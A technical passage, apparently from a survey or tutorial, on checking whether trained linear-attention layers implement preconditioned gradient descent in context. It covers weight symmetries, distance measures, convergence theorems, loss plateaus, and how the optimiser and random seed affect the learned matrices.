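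In softmax attention, weight settings that compute the same function normally have the same products KQ and OV. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves this for grouped-query attention, a common design in which several query heads share keys and values, provided the weight matrices have full rank and the heads differ. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that the heads can still be reordered, so head numbers don't correspond across runs. Linear attention leaves more freedom. A factor can move from KQ to OV, and with several heads the prediction depends only on the sum $\sum_h c_h U_h$. A tester should therefore add up linear heads before comparing anything, though softmax heads need a different treatment.

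The form of the extracted matrices also depends on how the code arranges tokens. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) writes each token as a row instead of a column, so the key-query product is the transpose of KQ, and the relevant value entries are in the last column instead of the last row.

With tokens in columns, the tester keeps the last row of OV and the first $d$ columns of KQ. In the example, this removes the entries 0.31, −0.12 and 0.27 from KQ, which are large enough to distort any distance computed on the whole matrix. These entries multiply the query's label slot, which holds a zero, so the loss does not depend on them. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) makes a similar point about the value matrix, where everything outside the last row keeps its initial value throughout training. Plots of the full matrices may therefore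 look clean partly because the weights started near zero, which leaves the irrelevant entries near zero after training.

In the example, OV gives $v = (0.00, 0.01)$ and $c = -2.00$, and KQ gives $u = (0.00, 0.01)$ and a $2 \times 2$ block $U$. To judge whether $u$ and $v$ are small, the tester should divide $v$ by $c$ and $u$ by the size of $U$, because moving a scalar factor between OV and KQ changes the raw entries but not these ratios. Both ratios are below 1% here.

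However, two vectors with equal ratios can raise the loss by very different amounts. For isotropic inputs with $d = 5$, $n = 20$, $c = 1$ and $U$ at its optimum of 0.77 times the identity, the loss is 1.15. A vector $v$ of length 0.1 raises it by 0.008, while a vector $u$ of the same length raises it by 0.385, about 50 times as much, because $u$ multiplies the average squared label. A $u$ that looks negligible beside $U$ can therefore increase the loss by a third. If neither vector is negligible, the matrix between $b$ and $x_q$ is $cU + vu^\top$, and the tester should compare that instead of $cU$.

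Multiplying $U$ by $c$ removes the free scale and sign. In the example,

$$cU = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.00 \\ -0.02 & 3.04 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is close to the prediction. The minus signs cancel. (If the model multiplies its output by −1 at the end, the tester has to do the same to $cU$.)

Von Oswald and colleagues remove the scale differently, by dividing KQ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying OV by the same number. KQ should then match the identity, apart from its last diagonal entry, and the corner of OV holds the step size. This is convenient when the target is the identity, but it fails if the diagonal entries average to nearly zero. A tester may also be tempted to look only at the rescaled KQ. Scale can move freely between KQ and OV, but the theory also predicts their combined scale, so that has to be tested too.

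That combined scale depends on the normaliser, and the formula assumes that the layer averages over its $n$ examples. A post in the ICLR 2024 blog track repeats the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues with a layer that instead divides the sum by the square root of the token dimension, $d + 1$. For ten examples in ten dimensions, a tester would have to multiply $cU$ from that layer by $10/\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.0, before comparing it with the formula.

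### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is the relative error, which is the Frobenius norm of the difference between $cU$ and the predicted matrix, divided by the Frobenius norm of the predicted matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, the relative error is 1.4%. This measure is sensitive to differences in scale, sign and direction, and it has no free parameters.

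Ahn and colleagues used a measure that ignores scale, the normalised Frobenius distance to a multiple of the identity:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(M, I) = \min_\alpha \frac{\lVert M - \alpha I \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F} .$$

The best $\alpha$ is the mean of the diagonal. The distance is 0 for any multiple of the identity and 1 for any matrix whose diagonal sums to zero. For a $5 \times 5$ matrix of independent standard normal entries, it is about 0.98. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, it is at most $\sqrt{1 - 1/d}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, so distances from different dimensions are not directly comparable.

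They compute both $\mathrm{Dist}(A, I)$, which is zero if the layer takes a plain gradient step, and $\mathrm{Dist}(\Sigma^{1/2} A\, \Sigma^{1/2}, I)$, which is zero if $A$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Multiplying $A$ by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ on both sides gives the matrix that the same layer would have if its inputs were first whitened, meaning transformed so that their covariance is the identity.

For the exact optimum of the example, $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.90, 3.08)$, the mean of the diagonal is 1.99. Both entries are 1.09 away from it, so the numerator is $1.09\sqrt{2} = 1.54$. Dividing by the norm of $A$, 3.21, gives a distance of 0.48. Whitening multiplies the entries by 1 and 0.25, which gives $\mathrm{diag}(0.90, 0.77)$. The mean is now 0.83, the numerator is 0.09 and the norm is 1.18, so the distance falls to 0.08.

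The layer is clearly not taking a plain gradient step, but the finite-prompt correction prevents even a perfectly trained layer from scoring zero after whitening. The difference from zero depends on the prompt length (0.20 with five examples and 0.02 with 100) and on how uneven the inputs are. The table gives the expected scores for a single layer with $n = 20$.

| Eigenvalues of Σ | Covariance of $w^*$ | Matrix | Before whitening | After whitening |
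|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25 | identity | one-layer optimum | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0.25 | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | one-layer optimum | 0.51 | 0 |
| 1, 0.25 | either | plain gradient step | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 | identity | one-layer optimum | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 | $\Sigma^{-1}$ | one-layer optimum | 0.78 | 0 |

The last two rows use the five eigenvalues from Ahn and colleagues' experiments on three-layer models. Their task vectors had covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the correct target score was zero. With the same measure and inputs but standard normal task vectors, a perfect single layer should score 0.31, which a tester could easily mistake for a failure.

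A worse problem with using zero as the target in that case is that the uncorrected inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ scores exactly zero after whitening, although its loss is higher than the true optimum's. Whitening with the predicted matrix $P$ fixes this, because $\mathrm{Dist}(P^{-1/2} A\, P^{-1/2}, I)$ is zero at the optimum for every prompt length and every covariance of the task vector.

Neither version detects a wrong step size or a reversed sign, or locates the error. Listing the eigenvalues of $cU$ next to the predicted ones takes little work and shows all three. If $\Sigma$ is not diagonal, the tester should first rotate $cU$ into the eigenbasis of $\Sigma$, where the optimum for standard normal task vectors is diagonal.

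### A trained layer against a tuned gradient step

The best-known test of a trained layer, published by von Oswald and colleagues in 2023, came before the formula. They trained a single-head linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. They drew each input coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 and each task vector from a standard normal distribution, and added no noise to the labels. They used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and 2,048 new prompts at every step. The weights started very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002. They repeated the training with five random seeds, and in some runs the loss can stay on a plateau for a long time before it falls.

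The control was the same layer with weights set by hand to compute one plain gradient step from zero. Its only free number was the learning rate, which the authors tuned on 10,000 prompts by trying a range of values. They then gave the trained layer and the control 10,000 new prompts and compared their predictions and sensitivities, meaning the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query input. Because the prediction is linear in the query, its sensitivity is the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted to the prompt. For the control, this vector is $\eta b$.

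The two losses were identical by the end of training. The sensitivities pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and the differences in sensitivity and in prediction were close to zero. The rerun on ICLR Blogposts found the same convergence at every prompt length it tried, and faster convergence for longer prompts. It also replaced the search for the learning rate with a formula, which in the present notation is

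$$\eta = \frac{\text{average of } y_q\, b^\top x_q}{\text{average of } \left(b^\top x_q\right)^2} .$$

This is the least-squares fit from the previous section, restricted to multiples of the identity. It took 10 milliseconds, compared with 10 seconds for the search.

The published settings do not seem to match the reported results. Inputs between −1 and 1 imply a lowest possible loss of 1.65 and an optimal step size of 1.52, but von Oswald and colleagues report a loss of about 0.2 for one gradient step. They also report 4.6 as the largest eigenvalue of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ across 10,000 prompts, which is too low for inputs in that range, since even the average eigenvalue would be 3.3. Both reported numbers fit inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 with a factor of one half in the loss, which give a minimum loss of 0.21 and an optimal step size of 6.06. The comparison with the control is unaffected,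 because they tuned the control on the same data. But anyone who reproduces the experiment and checks the absolute size of $cU$ could be wrong by a factor of four.

Agreement in outputs generally proves little about the mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the internal states of the same network. For in-context regression, the blog post applied the same output and sensitivity measures to bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence in both directions and has no attention. With two or more layers, these networks came so close to the control that the post could not rule out a gradient step, although their cosine similarity stayed slightly below 1. They have no KQ or OV to inspect, and there is no known construction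 that implements a gradient step in their weights.

A single linear attention layer is unusual because its outputs can carry the same information as its weights. When $u$ and $v$ are zero, its predictions on enough different prompts determine $cU$ completely, because the products of the entries of $b$ and $x_q$ vary independently. But knowing the matrix does not settle whether to call the computation gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one layer is also a kernel smoother, a method that adds up the example labels weighted by each example's similarity to the query. The two descriptions give the same formula when the similarity is $x_i^\top A x_q$. Von Oswald and colleagues prefer gradient descent because it extends naturally to several layers.

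A more serious limitation is that the inputs were isotropic, so the experiment could not distinguish plain from preconditioned gradient descent, however well the layer matched the control. Changing the input covariance would have been enough to distinguish them. With $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ and 20 examples, the best plain step has a loss of 0.25 and the best preconditioned step has a loss of 0.16.

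### Checks beyond matching outputs

Von Oswald and colleagues knew that different algorithms could produce similar outputs, so they added further checks. In one, they showed that the trained and constructed products matched visually, but they didn't report a distance between them. On a colour plot, a diagonal entry that is 5% too small looks much like a correct one.

They also interpolated between the trained and constructed weights by rescaling them, then averaging the two KQs and the two OVs. The resulting layer had the same loss as the two originals. This tests the weights themselves, since two layers with identical outputs can fail it. For example, if one layer has a KQ four times as large as the other's and an OV a quarter as large, their average without rescaling takes a step 1.56 times too long. If the two layers have opposite signs in both products, their average outputs zero.

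Once the scale is right, however, a single layer passes the interpolation test fairly easily. If $u$ and $v$ are zero and the step sizes agree, the averaged layer has the average of the two $cU$ matrices. The loss is a convex quadratic function of that matrix, so the averaged layer's loss is at most the larger of the two layers' losses. For a single layer, interpolation adds little to a direct comparison of the matrices. It is a harder test for deeper models, where the simple correction worked only for some seeds when each layer had its own weights.

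The trained layer and the control were also tested on prompts outside the training range, either by widening or narrowing the range of the inputs or, separately, by multiplying the task vector by a constant. In both cases the two got worse together. Doubling the inputs should multiply the loss of a one-step layer by about 41, while the loss of least squares would stay at zero.

Doubling all inputs adds no information about the weights. Every term in the output is cubic in the prompt, including the unwanted terms with $u$ and $v$, so each grows eightfold, and two such layers that agree on the original prompts must also agree on the rescaled ones. Doubling only the task vector can expose nonzero $u$ or $v$. The wanted term doubles, while $v^\top S U x_q$ does not change and $c\,m\,u^\top x_q$ grows fourfold, so either unwanted term would produce a mismatch. The layer also tracked the control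 on normal, exponential and Laplace inputs. Exponential inputs are always positive and so vary most along one direction, which makes an error in $U$ along that direction easier to detect.

In the last of these checks, the layer was applied repeatedly, although it had been trained with only one application. Both the trained layer and the control soon diverged. In the paper, multiplying each update by 0.75 made both reduce the loss steadily over 50 applications. In the blog post, 0.75 was not enough and 0.70 was needed. A short calculation suggests why the two results might differ. Along a direction in which the prompt's sample covariance has eigenvalue $s$, each application multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \lambda \eta s$, where $\lambda$ is the damping factor and $\eta$ is the step size. The error shrinks only if $\lambda \eta s$ is below 2. With a step size of 6.06 and the largest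 eigenvalue that von Oswald and colleagues report, 0.46 after division by ten, $\lambda$ has to be below 0.72. A factor of 0.75 would then reduce the error on most prompts but let it grow slowly on rare ones.

Applying the layer repeatedly also brings in matrix entries that can be ignored when testing a single pass. When the layer updates an example, that token's label is not zero, so the last column of KQ affects the score. The upper rows of OV change the inputs. Training never constrained these entries, and they were harmless here because they started near zero. A layer with a larger initialisation could match the prediction exactly in the first pass and still be wrong in the second.

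Finally, von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on a fixed set of prompts instead of continually generating new ones. The layer failed to align with gradient descent when the set was very small, but matched it almost perfectly with more than 2,048 prompts. This order of magnitude is consistent with viewing training as a least-squares fit. In ten dimensions, $U$ has 100 entries, which 128 prompts barely determine. With 2,048 prompts, the fit's excess error is roughly 100/2,048, or 5%.

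### Common errors and their traces

Most mistakes in this kind of test leave a recognisable pattern, which helps to separate them from real evidence against the gradient step.

| Error | Pattern in the matrices |
|---|---|
| Reading $W_K$ or $W_Q$ alone | No visible structure, although KQ is diagonal |
| Using the transpose of KQ | $U$ looks right, but large leftover entries appear where $u$ should be |
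| Assuming the wrong normaliser | Every entry of $cU$ is off by the same factor |
| Using $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the target for standard normal task vectors | Entries fall short of the target, most of all in low-variance directions |
| Ignoring short prompts in the training data | The same shortfall relative to the finite-prompt formula |
| Averaging KQ over runs before fixing scale and sign | Entries shrink or cancel, although each run matches |
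| Training on too few prompts | Scattered off-diagonal entries, and $u$ and $v$ not quite zero |
| Stopping on a plateau | Correct eigenvalues in high-variance directions, zeros in the others |

A shortfall in low-variance directions can come from the wrong target, short prompts or unfinished training. To tell these causes apart, the tester can solve the formula for $n$ using each eigenvalue of $cU$. If the target was wrong, every direction gives the nominal $n$. If the prompts were too short, every direction gives the same effective $n$, which is smaller than the nominal one. If training was unfinished, each direction gives a different $n$.

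Of these errors, stopping training on a plateau is the hardest to detect from the loss. One experiment by Zhang and colleagues used separate rank-one key and query matrices, prompts with 31 examples, and an input covariance with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted eigenvalues of $cU$ are 2.25, 2.92, 4.19 and 7.38. On the last plateau, the layer has learned the first three, but its value for the fourth and largest is still zero. The loss has fallen from 1 to 0.21, not far above its final value of 0.14, but the whitened distance is still 0.50, compared with 0.07 at the end of training. In general, if $k$ of the $d$ directions are missing and the rest are nearly right, this distance is close to $\sqrt{k/d}$.

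## Repeating the training from different initial weights

Comparing one trained layer with the formula tests only one training run. The loss is not convex in the weights, so a run from different initial weights could end at a different matrix or take longer to reach the same one. Researchers can repeat the training with several random seeds, or prove what happens for a whole class of initial weights.

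### Starts that provably reach the optimum

The convergence theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett covers one head with merged KQ and OV, trained by gradient flow on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. Write $\Gamma$ for the inverse of the predicted matrix:

$$\Gamma = \Sigma + \frac{\Sigma + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\, I}{n}.$$

The theorem requires initial weights of the form

$$W_{OV}(0) = s\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{KQ}(0) = s\begin{pmatrix} \Theta\Theta^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

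$$\lVert \Theta\Theta^\top \rVert_F = 1, \qquad \Theta\Sigma \neq 0, \qquad s > 0, \qquad s^2 \sqrt d\, \lVert\Gamma\rVert_{op} < 2,$$

where $\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{op}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. In other words, $u$ and $v$ start at zero, $c$ starts at $s$, and $U$ starts as a symmetric matrix of norm $s$ with no negative eigenvalues. From every such start, $cU$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$. To draw a valid start at random, one can fill a matrix $M$ with random numbers and use $MM^\top$, divided by its norm, as $\Theta\Theta^\top$.

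The limit on the scale $s$ is mild. For $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ and 20 examples, any $s$ below 1.13 satisfies it. The limit keeps the initial loss below the loss from always predicting zero. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the weights cannot converge to zero, the only other critical point they could reach from such a start.

Training can fail without the ban on negative eigenvalues. Suppose that the inputs are isotropic, $c$ starts at $s$ and $U$ starts at $-(s/\sqrt d)\, I$, so that every prediction has the wrong sign on average. Training then shrinks $c$ and $U$ in proportion, and both approach zero without crossing it, so the layer ends up predicting zero for every query. A tiny random change to the initial weights breaks the proportion and lets training move away from zero. Training from random initial weights will therefore practically never end there, although it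 can stay near zero for a long time if it starts close to the weights above.

The theorem also predicts the sizes of the separate factors. Gradient flow keeps $c^2 - \lVert U\rVert_F^2$ constant, and under the theorem's assumptions this difference is zero. In the two-dimensional example, the layer must therefore end with $c = 1.79$ and $U = \mathrm{diag}(0.50, 1.72)$. If $c$ starts at 3 and $U$ near zero, the difference stays at 9 and the layer ends with the same product $cU$, but with $c = 3.17$ and $U = \mathrm{diag}(0.28, 0.97)$.

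*In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai, 2024) extends the theorem to noisy labels and other task-vector covariances, for isotropic inputs and similarly restricted initial weights. Training again converges to the optimum for that training distribution. The paper assumes only that the task vectors average to zero, but a skewed distribution with zero mean would still push $u$ away from zero.

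The theorem doesn't cover a typical initialisation, which draws every entry independently and so gives a $U$ that isn't symmetric and linking blocks that aren't zero. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues closed part of this gap by showing that when $u$ and $v$ are zero, a merged layer with any number of heads is equivalent to a two-layer network without activation functions, whose inputs are the products of the entries of $b$ and $x_q$. Existing convergence proofs for such networks then apply to the attention layer.

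### Starts with nonzero linking blocks

Nonzero $u$ and $v$ are harder to cover. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) reports that training drives small nonzero linking blocks towards zero.

A short calculation suggests that when the weights are close to zero, $c$ and $U$ reinforce each other and grow exponentially at the rate $\lVert\Sigma^2\rVert_F$. The linking blocks $u$ and $v$ also reinforce each other, but they grow more slowly, at the rate $\lambda_1^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. For isotropic inputs with variance 1 in ten dimensions, the rates are 3.16 and 1, so $u$ and $v$ grow only about sevenfold while $c$ and $U$ grow 500-fold. Near the optimum, any remaining $u$ or $v$ adds to the loss, so training removes it.

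When the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, $c$ and $U$ lose most of this advantage. For $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$, the two rates are 1.002 and 1, and the loss has a second minimum where training can end. At that minimum, $c$ and $U$ are zero and $vu^\top$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0.90, 0)$, so the layer predicts with only the term $(v^\top b)(u^\top x_q)$ and does not use the second input direction. To use it, the layer would need nonzero $c$ and $U$, but these would also add the two terms that do not change sign with $w^*$. With 20 examples, those terms add more error than using the second direction removes. The loss at this minimum is 0.35, compared with 0.16 at the optimum.

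A run that starts close enough to this point stays there, however long it trains. Repeated training runs would show how often ordinary random starts end there. The trap disappears with more than 32 examples per prompt, or when the second variance is more than about 0.32 times the first, because the point then becomes a saddle, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions. The trap is easy to recognise from the weights. An unfinished run can also give a matrix close to $\mathrm{diag}(0.90, 0)$, but the whole matrix comes from $vu^\top$, with $c$ near zero, only in the trap.

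### One drop with merged keys and queries

From here on, $u$ and $v$ are zero. Define

$$R = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\, b\,(y_q - \hat y)\, x_q^\top \right] = \Sigma^2 - \mathbb{E}[S^2]\, cU\, \Sigma ,$$

the correlation that remains between the layer's error and the regressors $b x_q^\top$. It equals $\Sigma^2$ when the layer predicts zero and vanishes at the optimum. With the loss taken as half the squared error and time $t$ as the number of steps times the learning rate, gradient flow in a single merged head is

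$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \langle U, R \rangle, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = c\,R ,$$

where $\langle U, R\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Training stands still only at the merged layer's two sets of critical points, where either all the weights or all the entries of $R$ are zero. The point with zero weights is unstable. Zhang and colleagues show that, from a small random start, the loss stays on a plateau for a time of about

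$$t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{1}{\lVert \Sigma^2 \rVert_F} \ln \frac{1}{w_0},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial size of the weights, and then drops once.

For isotropic inputs with variance 1 and a very small start, they solved the whole trajectory. The layer's matrix is always a multiple $a(t)$ of the identity:

$$a(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt d\, t}}{\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{n}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt d\, t} - 1\right) + \sqrt d / w_0^2} .$$

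This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at the predicted value $n/(n+d+1)$. With $d = 5$, $n = 20$ and $w_0 = 0.01$, it reaches half of its final value of 0.77 at $t = 2.2$. If $w_0$ is a hundred times smaller, it reaches half at $t = 4.2$. In both cases the rise from 10% to 90% takes about one unit of time, so a smaller $w_0$ delays the drop without making it more gradual.

For anisotropic inputs, the matrix also changes shape. During the plateau, $U$ lines up with $\Sigma^2$, and it rotates towards $\Gamma^{-1}$ only as the loss falls. In the earlier example with input eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 examples per prompt, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^2$ are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so on the plateau the matrix is 16 times larger in the first direction than in the last. At the end of training it is 3.3 times larger in the last direction than in the first, so weights read during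 the plateau would show the preconditioning reversed.

Zhang and colleagues trained the merged layer at six initial weight scales, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$. Larger scales shortened the plateau in the loss, and at $10^{-1}$ the loss fell smoothly from the start. A loss curve without a plateau therefore isn't a sign that the layer has learned something else.

The loss can fall in stages even when the keys and queries are merged. Mainali and Teixeira studied a merged layer whose labels are vectors with as many entries as the inputs. OV then contains a $d \times d$ block instead of the single number $c$, and each direction has its own pair of weights. If the task matrices and the initial weights share the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, each direction follows its own S-shaped curve on a timescale proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. These separate curves produce the stages in the loss, but the layer still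 ends at $\Gamma^{-1}$. In a simulation with four directions, the final values were 0.97, 0.89, 0.70 and 0.58, and the predicted values were 0.97, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.57.

### One eigenvector at a time with separate keys and queries

In the simplest layer with separate keys and queries, which Zhang and colleagues analyse in most detail, each head $i$ has one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and one value weight $c_i$. The layer's matrix is the sum of $c_i k_i q_i^\top$ over the heads, and gradient flow becomes

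$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = k_i^\top R\, q_i, \qquad \frac{dk_i}{dt} = c_i R\, q_i, \qquad \frac{dq_i}{dt} = c_i R^\top k_i ,$$

where $R$ now contains the summed matrix instead of $cU$.

The loss now has many more stationary points. For any subset of the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, every gradient is zero if the heads together fit the predicted matrix on that subset and have no component outside it, even if $R$ is nonzero. Each of the $2^d$ subsets gives a different function. The empty subset gives the layer that predicts zero, the full subset gives the optimum, and the others give saddle points.

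When the initial weights are small, training visits only $d + 1$ of these functions, in a fixed order. At first $R$ is close to $\Sigma^2$, so the component of each key and query along an eigenvector grows at a rate proportional to the square of its eigenvalue. Growth is therefore fastest along the first eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue, and the head that grows first turns towards it. Once this head has fitted that direction, $R$ is zero there. The remaining heads are still small, and the largest remaining eigenvalue is the second, so the process repeats with the second eigenvector and continues until every direction has been fitted.

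Training would permanently skip an eigenvector only if no key or query had any component along it at the start. Such a run would not end at the predicted matrix, but randomly drawn weights always have some component in every direction.

The plateaus last longer than in the merged layer. Once a head has aligned with an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is $\lambda$, its key, query and value weights have equal size, and a single equation describes its growth:

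$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = \lambda^2 c_i^2 - \lambda^2 \gamma\, c_i^5 ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the matching eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. Growth stops when $c_i^3 = 1/\gamma$, which is the predicted eigenvalue. While $c_i$ is small, only the first term matters, and the time to escape from the plateau is about

$$t_{\text{escape}} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda^2\, c_i(0)} .$$

In the separate layer, the escape time is inversely proportional to the initial weight, whereas in the merged layer it depends only on the weight's logarithm. With the eigenvalues of the example, reducing the initial size from 0.1 to 0.02 lengthens the first plateau from about 12 to 21 units of time in the merged layer, and from about 62 to 312 in the separate one. From the same initial size, a head takes 16 times as long to learn the direction with eigenvalue 0.1 as the one with eigenvalue 0.4.

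Zhang and colleagues trained a layer with four such heads on the example six times, each time from different random initial weights. In all six runs the loss fell in four abrupt drops, with plateaus at the predicted heights, and later plateaus tended to last longer. The table lists the theory's predictions for each stage. Its last column gives the weights that the layer fits on average to prompts with task vector $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, in eigenvector coordinates.

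| Drops so far | Loss | Eigenvalues of the layer's matrix | Average fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2.25, 2.92, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.88, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 2.25, 2.92, 4.19, 0 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.25, 2.92, 4.19, 7.38 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.74 |

After two drops, the matrix is approximately $\mathrm{diag}(2.25, 2.92, 0, 0)$. Zhang and colleagues identify this as principal component regression, which fits a linear model using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. By the end of the same run, the layer approximates least squares on all four directions, so the correct description of its algorithm depends on when in training the weights are read.

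The name "principal component regression", like "least squares", should be used with caution here. The standard method computes the principal components from the data it fits. The layer uses the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are fixed in its weights, so it keeps the same directions even when a prompt's inputs vary mostly along another direction. The layer also still takes only one preconditioned gradient step. The preconditioner has rank two, so the step never moves the fitted weights in the other two directions.

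The loss has fewer plateaus when each head has more key-query pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained layers on eight-dimensional inputs, with six seeds for each head width. With one pair per head, the loss plateaued before the layer learned each of the eight eigenvectors. With two pairs, it plateaued clearly only before every second eigenvector, and with four, only before the first and fifth. The pairs in a head share one value weight. They all learn slowly while this weight is small, but once the first pair has made it grow, the others learn quickly. The layer can therefore learn several eigenvectors in quick succession without a clear plateau between them.

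The initial scale has the same effect as in the merged layer. In a sweep from 0.02 to 0.8, larger initial weights shortened all the plateaus, and the largest removed the steps from the loss curve. Intermediate scales gave a mixture of smooth decay and steps, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the loss curves of practical models. The curves looked similar but noisier in runs with 32 and 64 input dimensions. The theory of a fixed order applies to small initial weights, so a partly trained matrix that started with large weights may not contain exactly the leading eigenvectors.

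### Runs that appear to be stuck

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues found that the random seed strongly affected training. They trained a single-head linear attention layer from ten random starts. For some seeds, the loss barely fell for a very long time, then dropped suddenly to the loss achieved by one step of gradient descent. With two heads, training converged quickly and reliably.

They don't analyse the cause, but the theory suggests one. Near zero, the other factors limit how fast each factor can grow, so a head with a very small value weight, or one whose factors start with opposing signs, takes a long time to move away from zero. With two heads, the one with better initial weights can do so first.

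The escape times above do not carry over directly to these runs, because von Oswald and colleagues trained with Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so weights with tiny gradients can still change by fairly large amounts at each step. The plateaus in these runs also have a different cause from the staircase in the previous example. The inputs were isotropic and the key and query matrices were square, so there was no largest eigenvalue to learn first, and all directions shared one value weight.

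Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of steps will probably leave a few seeds with a nearly zero matrix. If the loss of those runs still equals the loss from always predicting zero, they have not started to learn and are not evidence of where training ends. Averaging them with the other runs would make the step size look too small, and leaving them out without comment would hide how much the timing varies.

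### The optimiser changes the order

Changing the algorithm that updates the weights, sometimes called the outer optimiser to distinguish it from the gradient step inside the model, can remove the staircase. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared gradient flow with a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon takes the gradient of each weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1, so a direction with a weak gradient gets as large a step as one with a strong gradient.

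They analysed the same linear attention layer with one key-query pair per head, as many heads as input dimensions, and small initial weights already aligned with the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Under gradient flow, the layer learned one head at a time, whereas under the simplified Muon, all heads grew together at the same constant speed and training passed through no saddles. For long prompts, the time to learn a direction was proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. In the four-dimensional example, the direction with the smallest variance would take only about 1.5 times as long to learn as the one with the largest.

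If every $c_i$, $k_i$ and $q_i$ has grown to the same size, the layer's matrix is a multiple of the identity, so someone who reads the weights early would wrongly conclude that the layer has learned plain gradient descent. In the example this lasts until the multiple reaches 2.25 and the loss is 0.22, when the first direction stops growing and the preconditioning begins to appear. Under gradient flow, the layer has almost the same loss on its last plateau, 0.21, but its matrix there is $\mathrm{diag}(2.25, 2.92, 4.19, 0)$. Two layers trained on the same data can therefore have nearly equal losses while one appears to use plain gradient descent and the other principal component regression.

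At the end of training both optimisers reach the same matrix, because only one matrix minimises the loss. This result applies only to problems with a single best function. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a two-layer softmax transformer to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, using steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On an unseen step of −2, the model trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent did almost as well as on the steps it had seen, while the model trained with the full version of Muon did poorly. Several functions fitted the training data, and the optimiser affected which one the model learned.

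The proof for linear attention also assumes a simplified optimiser that, unlike Muon, has no momentum and computes singular values exactly rather than approximating them. A report on trained weights should therefore name the optimiser as well as the initial scale, particularly if training may have stopped early.

### What different seeds have in common

Even after every run has finished, the heads can differ considerably between runs. Zhang and colleagues show that in a merged layer with several heads and small initial weights, the $U_i$ of all heads become parallel, so each head contributes a scaled copy of the whole matrix. For example, with two heads and the predicted matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0.90, 3.08)$, one run might end with value weights of 1.50 and −0.98, so that the first head contributes 70% of the matrix and the second 30%. Another seed could give a different split. The second head's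 contribution is still positive because its $U_i$ and value weight are both negative.

With separate rank-one keys and queries, each head learns one eigenvector, and the seed determines which. There are 24 ways to assign four eigenvectors to four heads. Within each head, flipping the signs of any two of the value, key and query weights also leaves the output unchanged. The table summarises the expected results for linear layers with $u = v = 0$ that start from small weights and train by gradient descent.

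| Quantity | Across seeds |
|---|---|
| Sum of $c_i U_i$ over heads at the end | Same |
| Heights of the loss plateaus | Same |
| Order in which separate keys and queries learn the eigenvectors | Same, if the eigenvalues are clearly different |
| Times of the drops | Different |
| Split of the matrix among merged heads | Different |
| Head that holds a given eigenvector | Different |
| Entries of $W_K$ and $W_Q$ | Different |

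Averaging one head over many seeds can be misleading. In the four-dimensional example, head 1 holds each eigenvector in about a quarter of the runs, so its average contribution is close to $\mathrm{diag}(0.56, 0.73, 1.05, 1.85)$, a quarter of the predicted matrix. This average makes it look as if every head computed the full preconditioned step with a small step size, when each head handles a single direction in any given run. Adding up the heads within each run before averaging avoids this error.

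## Testing whether the learned step adapts to the prompt

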